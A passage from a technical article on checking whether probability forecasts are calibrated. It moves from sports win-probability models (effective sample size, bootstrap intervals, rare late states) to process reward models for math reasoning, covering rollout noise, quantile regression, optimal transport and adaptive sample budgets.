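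As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin also require a total squared movement of at least 3 before relying on the test's usual normal approximation. A series that starts at 0.5 contributes 0.25 on average, so reaching 3 takes about 12 such series. Detecting a modest fault takes far more series. In their simulations of a forecaster who gave each new signal 85% of its proper weight, the test found the fault 25% of the time with 30 series and 63% with 100. The best of the autocorrelation tests, which check whether one change predicts the next, found it 14% of the time with 100 series.

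### A procedure for process reward models

Most of these tests could be applied to a PRM, but this is still a proposal rather than a published result. In narrower published work, Park and colleagues used the Brier score and ECE for PRMs, and Nikulkov checked whether later changes in a reward model's scores could be predicted from its earlier scores. *Martingale Score* (2025) tested language models' stated beliefs in a similar way, by regressing changes in belief on the earlier belief. The changes were consistently predictable, and models tended to become more convinced of what they already believed.

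Two other papers use the martingale property, but not to test a PRM's scores along a solution. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found that as a Llama model generated more answers to commonsense questions, their distribution drifted at first and then settled. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats a robot's success probability as a martingale to work out which actions in a failed attempt to penalize.

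#### Which prefixes to sample

The first step is to fix the continuation policy. The tester should generate several complete solutions to each of a set of new problems, using the model and settings planned for practice. The PRM should not select steps during generation, because that would change the policy. If the PRM will guide generation in practice, the guided runs need a separate test.

The tester should keep every solution, including the easy successes. Balancing the test set to have equal numbers of successes and failures distorts the calibration measurement. If 80% of solutions normally succeed and the tester discards enough successes to leave equal numbers, a group of prefixes with a correct forecast of 0.8 will succeed only 50% of the time in the test set.

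Testing whole paths requires a score for every prefix, starting with the problem alone. The scorer in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* processes text from left to right and outputs a score at a marker after each step, so one pass over a finished solution produces all the scores without using later text. A scorer that used the whole text for every score would need a separate pass for each prefix.

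For a calibration surface, each solution should contribute one prefix at each stage. All prefixes of a solution share its outcome, so 1,000 solutions with 20 steps each provide far less information than 20,000 independent forecasts. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole problems, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) does for agents' tasks.

#### How to align answers of different lengths

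Unlike a basketball game, which has a fixed regular time, a solution has no known halfway point until it ends. Comparing all solutions at 50% of their final length can therefore make a perfect forecaster look wrong.

Suppose half of the solutions end after 4 steps and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half end after 8 steps and succeed 40% of the time. After 2 steps they all look the same, so the right forecast for each is 0.6. After 4 steps the short ones have ended, and the right forecast for the rest is 0.4. If we compare solutions at 50% of their final length, the short ones are at step 2, where their forecast is 0.6 but they succeed 80% of the time. The correct forecasts look wrong because the comparison uses the final length, which the forecaster could not know.

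The stage should be defined by something known at the time, such as the number of steps or tokens so far, or the share of a fixed token budget already used. Solutions that have ended drop out of the later stages. This doesn't bias the check, but later stages will contain a larger share of problems that take long solutions. A higher ECE at step 20 than at step 5 may therefore reflect harder problems rather than a worse scorer.

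We also have to choose how to fill in the scores between two steps. Yeh and colleagues interpolate linearly between successive forecasts, which uses the later forecast before it exists. This hardly matters in a game with hundreds of updates, and Pipping-Gamón and Wyner obtained similar results when they carried the last forecast forward. It could matter a lot in a solution with ten steps, so carrying the last available score forward is safer there.

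#### Which tests need rollouts

Most of the tests need only finished solutions and their outcomes:

| Test | Data needed | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration surface | Finished solutions with outcomes | Errors at particular stages |
| Brier score against a simple regression | The same | A scorer that adds little to obvious information |
| First crossing of a threshold | The same | Overconfidence at the moment a system would act |
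| Peak scores of failed solutions | The same | Too many failures that once looked nearly certain to succeed |
| Movement against uncertainty reduction | The same | Overreaction or underreaction to new steps |
| Average of the next scores | Several sampled next steps, no outcomes | Predictable changes at one prefix |
| Error at a single prefix | Full rollouts | A wrong value for that prefix |
| Change of continuation policy | Full rollouts from the new policy | Scores that apply only to the old policy |

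ESPN's result is a good reason to include the simple regression. For a PRM, the regression could use the step number, the length so far and the PRM's score for the problem before the solution begins. If the PRM's estimates aren't better than the regression's, the content of the steps is adding little to them.

The peak test counts the solutions that reach a score of 0.9 and then fail. If the scores for 1,000 problems average 0.6 before the first step, and none starts above 0.9, there should be on average at most 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 67 such solutions. A count well above 67 is evidence against the scorer. A count below 67 is only weak evidence for it, because scores that change once per step make large jumps. The first-crossing test is more informative in this case because jumps do not affect it.

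Comparing a prefix's score with the average score of possible next steps takes less compute than running full rollouts. The model writes, say, 50 different next steps from the same prefix, and the PRM scores each of them. If the prefix scored 0.60 and the next steps average 0.70, the scores aren't coherent at that point. This test doesn't show which score is wrong, and a PRM that always gives the same score would pass it, so it can only supplement tests that use outcomes.

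Checking the probability for one particular prefix requires rollouts, because a single outcome is almost no evidence about a probability. Rollouts are also the only way to test prefixes that a model would rarely write, such as those with planted errors, or to find out whether the scores are still accurate for a different model.

The share f of k rollouts that succeed is a noisy estimate, so the squared difference between the score and f overstates the scorer's squared error on average. Subtracting f(1 − f)/(k − 1) corrects for this. For example, if a prefix scores 0.9 and 5 of 8 rollouts succeed, the raw squared difference is 0.076 and the corrected estimate is 0.042. These corrected estimates are useful only when averaged over many prefixes, and some will be negative.

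The same noise makes rollout frequencies unsuitable for the movement test. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that independent errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to the expected movement at each step. With 8 rollouts and a true probability of 0.5, σ² is 0.031, so the noise alone would add about 0.63 over ten steps. A coherent series that starts at 0.5 has an expected total movement of only 0.25. The movement test should therefore use the PRM's own scores, followed by the actual outcome.

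## How much data do late and rare states need?

All the plays in a game share one result, so a million plays do not supply a million independent outcomes. Pelechrinis (2017), in *iWinRNFL*, fitted a football model to 295,844 plays from 1,792 games, or about 165 plays a game. At that rate, a million plays would come from roughly 6,000 games. Recording every second produces even more observations per game. Maddox, Sides and Harvill (2022), in *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability*, tested basketball models on 6,590,576 observations, which is about 2,300 games' worth of seconds.

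Counting the same outcome many times mostly distorts the stated uncertainty. If a team is a 70% favourite for 50 plays in a row and then wins, those 50 plays amount to one success. Pelechrinis's regression counts each play separately, and every coefficient comes out significant at the 0.001 level. In the worst case, where the later plays of a game add no information to the first, the true standard errors would be √165 ≈ 13 times larger than those calculated this way.

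The worst case is too pessimistic, though, because a game passes through many situations and provides some evidence about each. The amount of evidence is hard to measure on real games because nobody knows the true win probabilities.

### A football game with known win probabilities

In *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025) invented a version of American football simple enough to solve exactly. The field has a midfield line, one line on either side of it, and a goal at each end. On every play the ball moves one line left or right with equal probability. A team scores one point when the ball reaches its opponent's end, and the ball then returns to midfield. From there the next score takes four plays on average. The game lasts 56 plays, and a coin toss settles a tie. Backward induction gives the true win probability for every combination of time,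 ball position and score.

The size of the simulation matches a real dataset. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023), by the same three researchers, studied fourth-down decisions, where a team chooses between kicking and trying to keep the ball. It used 229,635 first-down plays from 4,101 games, an average of 56 a game, and found far more uncertainty about the best choice than sports media analysts express.

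For the simulation, Brill and colleagues trained boosted decision trees, a common choice for football, on time, ball position and score. They varied how many plays came from each game while holding the total number of plays constant. The error rose steadily as more plays shared a result. They then worked out how many fully independent plays, each from a different game, would give the same accuracy as complete games:

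| Complete games | Plays | Independent plays with the same accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,050 | 114,800 | 36,120 | 31% |
| 4,101 | 229,656 | 128,296 | 56% |
| 8,202 | 459,312 | 387,016 | 84% |

The third column is the effective sample size. Brill and colleagues summarise the middle row as 8 years of independent results instead of 16. The equivalent dataset has 128,296 games with one play from each, rather than half as many complete games, so a complete game is worth about 31 independent plays. Keeping only one play per game would make the data independent, but it gave much worse estimates than keeping them all.

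A game is worth so many plays because it contributes at most one play to any exact combination of time, position and score. Shared results therefore would not make any single entry in a simple table of counts less accurate. They reduce accuracy when a model pools neighbouring moments, which often come from the same games. That may be why the ratio improves with more data, because the trees need to pool less. Because the loss comes from pooling, the ratio depends on the model, and 56% won't necessarily hold elsewhere. Brill and colleagues expect a lower figure for real football, which has many more situations.

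Their split of the error doesn't cleanly separate bias from variance. What they call squared bias compares each fitted model with the truth, so it already includes variance, and their total error then adds the variance again. The effective sample size compares two totals that both count variance twice, which should limit the resulting error.

#### How wide an honest interval is

Brill and colleagues also tested the bootstrap, the usual way to put an interval around an estimate. An analyst draws a new dataset from the old one with replacement, refits the model, and repeats. The middle 90% of the refitted estimates form the interval, which should contain the true win probability 90% of the time. With 4,101 games and 101 refits, it did not:

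| What the analyst resamples | True value inside the interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Single plays | 60% | 2.7 points |
| Whole games | 71% | 3.6 points |
| Whole games, then plays within each | 76% | 4.2 points |
| The same, but only 35% as many games | 90% | 6.3 points |

Resampling individual plays treats them as independent and does worst. Resampling whole games does better but still understates the uncertainty. Brill and colleagues attribute this to the reuse of old observations, which cannot show everything a new sample would. Another likely reason is that refitting measures how much the estimates vary but misses any error they share, such as error from smoothing.

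In a toy game with three inputs and 16 seasons of data, intervals wide enough to reach their stated coverage overall averaged 6.3 percentage points in width, or about 3 points either side of the estimate. Coverage was still uneven, at about 85% for true probabilities near 0.3 and 0.7. The 35% figure can't be used for real sports, because Brill and colleagues found it by comparing intervals with the true probabilities, which are unknown in real games. They suggest tuning the bootstrap on a realistic simulator instead, but one of their contacts needed eight months to build one.

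### Rare states and extreme forecasts

Two problems with late forecasts are easy to confuse. A situation may have come up in very few past games, which makes its probability hard to estimate. A forecast near 0 or 1 is also hard to check, even with data from thousands of games, because the unlikely result rarely happens.

Deshpande and Jensen (2016), in *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning*, give an extreme case of the first problem. In seven seasons of data, only one home team trailed by 18 points after exactly five minutes. It won, so a table of counts gives such teams a 100% chance of winning. Rare states can also occur early, as this one did. In the simulated football, the errors were worst early in the game, when large leads are unusual.

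Scarce data is harder to deal with in late states, because states that look similar no longer have similar values. With 36 minutes left, Stern's formula gives a home team a 55% chance of winning if it trails by two and 66% if it leads by two. With one minute left, the figures are 20% and 82%. An analyst can safely combine games with these two scores early on, but not at the end.

The second problem is a matter of arithmetic. The standard error of a success rate p from n independent games is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a standard error of s takes

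n = p(1 − p) / s²

For half a percentage point at 98%, that is 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.005² = 784 games. At 99% it is 396. The lower number is misleading, however, because half a point is a quarter of a 2% failure rate but half of a 1% failure rate. The last column holds the relative error constant:

| Success rate | Games for a standard error of half a point | Games for a standard error of a quarter of the failure rate |
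|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 16 |
| 90% | 3,600 | 144 |
| 98% | 784 | 784 |
| 99% | 396 | 1,584 |
| 99.9% | 40 | 15,984 |

Which column matters depends on how the estimate is used. Half a point is negligible to someone ranking two teams, but a failure rate of 2% instead of 1% doubles the losses for a bettor, or for a system that stops checking its work once its estimate reaches 99%.

These are independent games that all received the forecast being checked. Only some of an NBA season's games reach 98% at any given moment, so the few apparent late errors in ESPN's forecasts are hard to interpret.

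### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for a rare state is to pool it with its neighbours and add imaginary games. Deshpande and Jensen count games within three seconds and two points of the situation, then calculate

Estimate = (wins + imaginary wins) / (games + imaginary games)

They add 350 imaginary games, which hardly change the estimates for common situations but dominate those for rare ones. This is a form of shrinkage, since it pulls the estimate towards the imaginary games' win rate. For deficits of up to about 18 points, half of the imaginary games are wins. Suppose the window around the 18-point deficit contains the one win and ten losses. The estimate is then (1 + 175) / (11 + 350) = 49%, which is better than 100% but still far too high for a team so far behind.

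Maddox and colleagues chose their imaginary games more carefully. They asked 14 basketball experts, including people in NBA front offices, for the chances of winning at various leads and times. For a team at least 15 points behind in the first six minutes, they add 6 wins and 54 losses. Adding these to the same invented record of 1 win in 11 games gives 7/71 = 10%, while Stern's formula gives 18%. The estimate is mostly the experts' opinion, because the 60 imaginary games far outnumber the 11 in the record.

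Pooling can also make a sample look larger than it is. At one point in the first quarter, Deshpande and Jensen's window for a tied score contained 17,724 "games", although their whole dataset has 8,365, because the window spans seven seconds and can count the same game once per second. They report standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points for common situations at that time, but these treat every entry as independent. The true figures could be up to √7 ≈ 2.6 times as large.

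Smoothing across scores has a long history in football too. An early public model by the analyst Brian Burke, which Zimmerman (2023) describes in *Estimating the Probability of Winning an NFL Game Using Random Forests*, grouped plays by score, time and field position and also used data from similar groups. Smoothing blurs the differences between scores even where a small difference decides the game. Maddox and colleagues therefore narrow their window from two points either side to one when three minutes remain, and stop pooling scores in the last minute. Their last-minute estimates are less blurred but use less data.

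Another option is a monotonicity constraint, which ensures, for example, that a bigger lead never lowers a team's estimated chance of winning. *Introducing Grid WAR* (Brill and Wyner, 2022) estimates the chance that a baseball team wins after its starting pitcher has allowed a given number of runs through a given number of innings. Estimates from a table of counts for one league and season violated the constraint in places. Boosted trees with the constraint built in still overfitted, especially where the pitcher had allowed many runs. The constraint fixes the order of the estimates but not their level, so a lucky result in a rare state can still raise the estimates for neighbouring states.

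Brill and Wyner settled on a formula instead. It assumes that runs in each inning follow a Poisson distribution, with a scoring rate that varies between teams, and calculates the win probability from that. This replaces a table with a few parameters, but it also assumes that innings are independent given the teams' strength. They call that assumption technically false but justify it by the sensible results.

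Analysts can also model how each play leads to the next state, then calculate or simulate the rest of the game. Each play then has its own outcome, so it matters much less that plays from the same game share a final result. Brill and colleagues recommend exploring this approach for football, but warn that stronger assumptions bring more bias, as they did in the chained cricket model.

In *A Markov Chain Approach to Win Probability in Rugby Union*, Watts and Pipping-Gamón (2026) apply the method to one season, with 105 matches for training. That would be very few for a direct count of wins, but the matches contained 28,052 phases of play, or about 83 for each of the model's 336 combinations of time, field position and score. Where a combination never occurred, they pooled data across scores. For a home team leading 21–14 in the middle of the second half, with the ball near halfway, the chain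 gives a 78% chance of a win and a 5% chance of a draw.

The categories are coarse, however. "Middle" covers everything except the first and last two minutes of a half, so the chain gives a seven-point lead the same value with 35 minutes left as with three. Even so, its mean squared error on 27 test matches was 0.183, against 0.182 for a logistic regression that used the exact time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.009 in the regression's favour to 0.005 in the chain's. Always predicting an even chance gave an error of 0.238, so the test shows that both models are useful but not which is better.

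That interval comes from resampling whole matches. Resampling this way adds no information, and its main drawback is that the results look less impressive. It also holds the fitted models fixed, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from training on only 105 matches.

### Model outputs

The prefixes of a solution share one final result, like the plays of a game. Pelechrinis points out that nobody can replay a real game from the same position. A language model, however, can complete the same prefix as many times as the developer's budget allows, which gives each prefix its own set of outcomes.

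Sampling eight rollouts from each step of a 20-step solution takes 160 completions, all for one problem. If a scorer's estimate of that problem's difficulty is wrong, its scores for all 20 prefixes will probably be off in the same direction. If the only goal is to measure the scorer's average calibration, 160 problems with one prefix and one completion each would therefore be more informative.

Every basketball game reaches the final minute, but most solutions end long before the longest ones do, so late steps have less data, and that data can come mostly from harder problems. Suppose a model attempts 500 easy problems and 500 hard ones once each. At each step, a solution has a 20% chance of ending if the problem is easy and a 5% chance if it is hard. After 20 steps, about 6 solutions to easy problems and 179 to hard ones are still going. If solutions succeed 90% of the time on easy problems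 and 40% on hard ones, the success rate among those still going is 42%, compared with 65% overall.

A scorer trained on these solutions would learn that long answers tend to fail, which is correct for this model and this mix of problems. But its training data includes only six long solutions to easy problems, so it could badly underrate a more verbose model that takes 20 steps on every problem. Collecting more data at random would be inefficient, because 97% of the new long solutions would again be for hard problems. It would be better to sample more solutions to easy problems, keep the long ones, and reweight them to match their real frequency.

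Not all of the sports remedies carry over to text. A neural network already pools prefixes that it represents similarly, although nobody chooses which prefixes get pooled. Adding imaginary successes and failures works for rollouts as it does for games. Monotonicity constraints are harder to use because text has no equivalent of the score. A solution that is longer or has more correct steps is not necessarily closer to success.

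#### What eight rollouts can tell

If a prefix has success probability r, the number of successes in N rollouts follows a binomial distribution (*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, 2026). The probability that all of eight rollouts succeed is therefore r⁸, which is 43% for r = 0.9, so even a prefix that fails one time in ten will often succeed in all eight.

To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves open, solve r⁸ = 0.05. The answer is r = 0.69, so a failure rate of up to 31% remains compatible with the record at 95% confidence. More rollouts help slowly:

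| Rollouts, all successful | Chance of this if the true value is 0.9 | Highest failure rate not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 31% |
| 32 | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3.0% |
| 299 | practically zero | 1.0% |

Failures work the same way, so a prefix from which the model succeeds 10% of the time will often get a label of 0, whether the labels are soft or hard.

If all eight rollouts from a prefix succeed, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives an estimated success probability of 9/10 = 0.90. This is the right average for such prefixes if all success probabilities were equally likely beforehand. It is too low if most prefixes are nearly certain to succeed, as on easy problems. A developer could estimate the distribution of success probabilities from other prefixes and choose the number of imaginary successes and failures to match.

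In training, errors in single soft labels partly cancel because the scorer averages over similar prefixes. They are more harmful when a developer uses the counts to select data. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* argues that a positive hard label is less reliable when few rollouts succeeded, and uses the average success share of a solution's positive steps as a measure of its reliability. Selecting solutions by that measure alone would favour prefixes where success is nearly certain. The scorer would then see fewer uncertain prefixes, for which it most needs examples. (Some process reward models instead learn to predict how reliable their own scores are.)

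#### How early the outcome is settled

Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, measured how much of an answer a model has to write before success is likely. They took the 500 problems in MATH-500 and had two 7-billion-parameter models write one solution to each, always choosing the most probable next token. They then cut each solution at 50% and 75% of its length and ran 32 rollouts from each cut:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-Math | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen |
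|---|---|---|
| All solutions: success rate at least 0.8 from the halfway point | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| All solutions: at least 0.8 from the three-quarter point | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Correct solutions: still below 0.8 at the halfway point | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| Correct solutions: still below 0.8 at the three-quarter point | 7.1% | 8.6% |

For about three quarters of the problems, success was already likely halfway through the solution. Some were probably easy enough that success was likely before the model wrote anything, but the table does not show which ones.

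Hwang and Kim call the last two rows late recovery, but they count a solution with a 75% chance of success as a recovery if it turns out correct. The figures are therefore an upper limit on how often a model rescued a solution that was likely to fail.

Sampling error also makes the 0.8 threshold imprecise. With 32 rollouts, a success rate near 0.8 has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the estimate for a prefix with a true value of 0.85 would fall below the threshold about one time in five. The differences between the two models are small enough to be explained by sampling error.

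The late-recovery rows include only correct solutions, so they don't show how often an unsettled solution succeeds. We can estimate this roughly for Qwen2.5-Math by assuming that 82.5% of its solutions were correct, the accuracy Hwang and Kim report for the model before their own training. At the halfway point, 133 of the 500 solutions were below 0.8, and about 70 of those ended correctly. At the three-quarter point, 89 were below 0.8, and about 29 of those, or one in three, ended correctly.

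Those 89 are the late prefixes on which a scorer's judgement matters most, and a benchmark of 500 problems supplies too few of them for a precise test. With one outcome per prefix, their success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Reducing that to half a point would take about 8,800 such prefixes, which would require about 50,000 problems. Extra rollouts from each prefix would lower these numbers, but only to a limited extent, because they average out the randomness of individual completions and not the differences between problems.

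## How well calibrated are process reward models, and can they be corrected?

Process reward models (PRMs) tend to overestimate the chance of success. In the main study, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates ranged from 10 to 51 percentage points for one leading PRM. Retraining a PRM on rollouts from the model that will finish the solutions removes much of this error. But the correction can fail on harder problems, and each new model needs its own rollouts.

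### How large is the error?

Park and colleagues tested three PRMs on solutions from six language models. Each language model wrote eight solutions to every problem. The researchers then cut each solution after every step and had the same language model complete each prefix eight times. They used the share of correct completions as the true success probability.

The table shows the uncorrected results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM they studied most closely. They used the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US high-school contest much harder than MATH-500.

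| Generator | MATH-500: solved in one attempt | Brier score | ECE | AIME: solved in one attempt | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 0.241 | 0.279 | 0.4% | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 0.205 | 0.237 | 2.7% | 0.227 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69.7% | 0.154 | 0.155 | 9.3% | 0.330 | 0.401 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.9% | 0.101 | 0.098 | 8.9% | 0.289 | 0.355 |
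| R1-Llama 8B | 67.3% | 0.161 | 0.131 | 7.8% | 0.385 | 0.476 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 0.148 | 0.110 | 14.1% | 0.414 | 0.508 |

These Brier scores compare each forecast with the share of rollouts that succeed instead of a single result, so a perfect forecaster would score close to zero. Sampling noise from eight rollouts adds at most 0.03. Overestimates account for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH-500 and for more than 96% on the AIME.

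Park and colleagues conclude that the overestimate is worst when smaller models complete the reasoning. The MATH-500 figures fit this, with an ECE nearly three times as high for the weakest generator as for the strongest. On the AIME, however, the weakest generator has the smallest error, and the two R1 models, which reason at length, have the largest. Perhaps the PRM detects the weak model's mistakes but misses flaws in long, plausible reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

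Some of the error may come from reading the scores as something they were never meant to be. Zhang and colleagues built this PRM to judge the current step, so a sound first step on an AIME problem should score high even if the generator will almost certainly fail. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, report figures that fit this explanation. With R1-Qwen on the AIME, the ECE was 0.77 for Qwen's PRM but only 0.22 for Math-Shepherd, which learned from rollouts. (Their 0.77 is well above the 0.51 in the table for the same PRM and generator, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.)

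### Why one score cannot suit every generator

Before a solution begins, a PRM's only input is the problem, so its score is the same whichever model will answer. On an average MATH-500 problem, the smallest Llama succeeds 23% of the time and the larger Qwen 80%. A score of 0.51 would be off by about 28 points for both, and any other score would be further off for one of them. The PRM could be calibrated for a fixed mix of the two models, but not for each separately.

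The style of the existing steps may indicate which model wrote them, but that doesn't help if a different model writes the rest.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts. If q is the true success probability of a prefix under a given generator, then

score − q(new generator) = [score − q(training generator)] + [q(training generator) − q(new generator)]

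Suppose a process reward model (PRM) scores a prefix at 0.85. From that prefix, the generator that produced the PRM's training labels succeeds 80% of the time, and a new generator succeeds 30% of the time. The score is 0.55 too high for the new generator: 0.05 is the PRM's error in estimating the original generator's success rate, and 0.50 comes from the change of generator. More training labels from the original generator can reduce only the 0.05.

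Qiao and colleagues measured the errors of a process reward model (PRM) for mathematical questions with images. The errors were centred on zero for new problems from a dataset used in training, but they were much larger on a dataset left out of training. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter model finished the solutions, the PRM's scores were too high on average.

### Why rescaling the scores falls short

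Temperature scaling is the simplest standard correction. It divides the log-odds of every score r by a constant T, chosen to minimise the error on calibration data:

corrected score = σ( ln(r / (1 − r)) / T )

Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.75, and T = 10 lowers it to 0.55, but no value of T can lower it below 0.5. The method is therefore of little use for AIME prefixes that score 0.9 but succeed one time in ten.

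Histogram binning avoids that limit by replacing each score with the success rate in its bin. Isotonic regression does much the same with a step function that never decreases. But both methods give equal corrected scores to prefixes with equal raw scores. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 both to easy prefixes that succeed 90% of the time and to hard ones that succeed 30% of the time. If the calibration data contain equal numbers of each, both scores become 0.6. This is right on average, but 0.3 too low for the easy prefixes and 0.3 too high for the hard ones, so the errors would no longer cancel on a test of only hard problems.

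Park and colleagues found the same pattern. The three methods often helped with the smallest Llama, whose scores were too high almost everywhere, but typically failed on the AIME when they had been calibrated on easier problems.

### Quantile regression

Park and colleagues instead retrained a small part of the PRM, so that the correction could depend on the type of problem and the position of the step. They trained it on rollouts from 500 problems in the MATH training set. The new version predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. A 10% quantile of 0.3 for a prefix means that about one in ten similar prefixes have a success probability below 0.3.

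For a quantile level β, a predicted quantile q and an observed share of successful rollouts s, the loss is

Loss = β × max(0, s − q) + (1 − β) × max(0, q − s)

and training averages it over the three levels. With β = 0.1, an overestimate costs nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. Raising q slightly adds 1 − β to the loss for every share below q and saves β for every share above it. The two effects balance when a fraction β of the shares lie below q, which is the definition of the quantile.

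With the 50% quantile as the forecast, the ECE fell to between 0.09 and 0.15 on MATH-500 and to below 0.10 for every generator on the AIME. The AIME results are less impressive than they look, because a forecaster that always gave zero would have an ECE roughly equal to the average success rate, which is below 0.10 for five of the six generators. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this forecaster's ECE would be about 0.03, compared with 0.08 for the corrected PRM. With all bins weighted equally, the average gap for this generator fell only from 0.46 to 0.40, so the few prefixes that still received high scores were mostly still overrated.

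### Setting a sample budget

Calibrated scores can tell a system how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To find at least one correct answer with probability C, a system needs

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. Park and colleagues call this approach instance-adaptive scaling.

Suppose C = 0.95 and the PRM estimates that each attempt at a problem has a 0.8 probability of success. The formula gives 1.86, so the system generates two solutions. If the true probability is 0.2, it needs 14 solutions, and two will include a correct one only 36% of the time. The opposite error is less harmful. If the estimate is 0.2 and the true probability is 0.8, the system generates 12 more solutions than it needs but almost certainly finds a correct answer.

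This asymmetry is the reason for using a low quantile. Suppose half of the problems with the same PRM score have a success probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The mean is 0.5, which leads to five attempts, and these include a correct answer only 67% of the time on the harder half. The 10% quantile is 0.2, which leads to 14 attempts, enough for both halves.

Rollout noise makes the low quantile more cautious than intended. If every prefix had a true success probability of 0.5, the 10% quantile of the observed success rates from eight rollouts would be 0.25, and the system would make 11 attempts when five would be enough.

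Park and colleagues tested the rule with C = 0.99, the 10% quantile and a maximum of 64 solutions. The original PRM still chose the final answer, so the comparison isolates the effect of the budget. Percentages in brackets show the share of the 64 solutions used:

| Generator and problems | One solution | Best of 64 | Adaptive, original PRM | Adaptive, corrected PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (2%) | 46.2% (64%) |
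| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% (2%) | 62.2% (36%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (2%) | 83.7% (23%) |
| R1-Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% (2%) | 85.7% (31%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 8.9% | 11.7% | 9.2% (2%) | 18.9% (91%) |
| R1-Qwen 7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% (2%) | 18.0% (96%) |

With the original PRM, the system generated an average of 1.04 solutions per MATH-500 problem. A budget of one solution requires a score of at least 0.99, so the PRM must have given at least 96% of the problems such a score before any solution steps were generated. With the corrected PRM, the system kept most of the benefit of generating 64 solutions per MATH-500 problem while using a quarter to two thirds of the compute.

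The rule used nearly the whole budget on the AIME, as it is designed to do on hard problems. Its accuracy should then be close to that of the fixed budget, but it was 7 points higher for one generator and 9 points lower for the other. With only 60 problems, these differences are probably mostly due to chance.

The formula assumes that the system will select a correct answer if it has generated one, so a better-calibrated budget can't fix poor selection. When ReasonEval, another of the three PRMs, chose among 64 solutions by R1-Llama on MATH-500, accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 67.3% for a single solution.

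Park and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the low quantile. With their settings, the guaranteed success rate is at most 0.99 × 0.9 = 89%. The guarantee requires an unlimited budget, perfect selection and test problems that resemble the calibration problems. AIME problems don't meet the last condition.

The same rule can set the width of a beam search. If a system holds eight prefixes, the lowest has a quantile of 0.2 and C is 0.95, the rule gives 14 attempts, or about two continuations per prefix. In single runs on MATH-500, this version used 37% to 99% as many generations as ordinary beam search, and its accuracy ranged from about 1 point lower to 15 points higher.

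### Conditional optimal transport

Quantile regression predicts each quantile separately, so the quantiles can cross. For example, a model might put the median at 0.7 and the 90% quantile at 0.6, even though the 90% quantile can't be lower than the median. Quantile regression also predicts only the quantile levels chosen before training.

Ma and colleagues avoid both problems with optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least movement. For distributions on a line, this never changes the order of the points. They train a network to turn the PRM's scores into the distribution of rollout success rates, also giving it the PRM's internal representation of the prefix. This mapping is the slope of a function that the network's design forces to be convex, and the slope of a convex function never decreases. The quantiles therefore can't cross, and a user can choose any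 quantile level without retraining.

Having the whole predicted distribution allows a less cautious budget than relying on one low quantile. Ma and colleagues average the chance of at least one success over the distribution and choose the smallest N for which this average reaches C. In the example with half the problems at 0.2 and half at 0.8, this gives 11 attempts, compared with five from the mean and 14 from the 10% quantile. With 11 attempts, the chance of at least one success reaches 95% on average, but only 91% on the harder half.

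The table shows the average change in Brier score relative to the uncorrected PRM:

| PRM | Problems | Optimal transport | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | MATH | 44% lower | 25% lower |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | AIME | 66% lower | 47% lower |
| ReasonEval | MATH | 18% lower | 21% lower |
| ReasonEval | AIME | 44% lower | 36% lower |
| Math-Shepherd | MATH | 6% lower | 16% higher |
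| Math-Shepherd | AIME | 52% higher | 62% higher |

The MATH rows include the problems used to train the corrections, so the AIME rows are the better test. Even there, the setup favours transport over quantile regression. The quantile regression here is a single linear layer on a frozen PRM, whereas Park and colleagues retrained part of the PRM. The quantile regression also uses the median as its forecast, while transport uses the mean, which gives transport an advantage on the Brier score. The table therefore doesn't show that transport is better than Park and colleagues' original method.

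Much of the calibration error also remains. With Qwen's PRM on the AIME, the ECE after transport was between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six generators.

Ma and colleagues attribute failures like the one with Math-Shepherd to base PRMs that rank prefixes unreliably, but their figures also suggest another cause. On the MATH problems, most of Math-Shepherd's error with R1-Qwen came from scores that were too low, so a correction learned there would raise them. R1-Qwen usually fails on the AIME, so raising the scores is the wrong correction there. The Brier score rose from 0.17 to 0.47, and almost all of the new error was overestimation.

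### Learning from rollout counts

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* takes a different approach with BetaPRM, which learns how far to trust each score while it learns the score itself. It predicts a Beta distribution for the success probability, described by a mean μ and a concentration κ. The standard deviation is

σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

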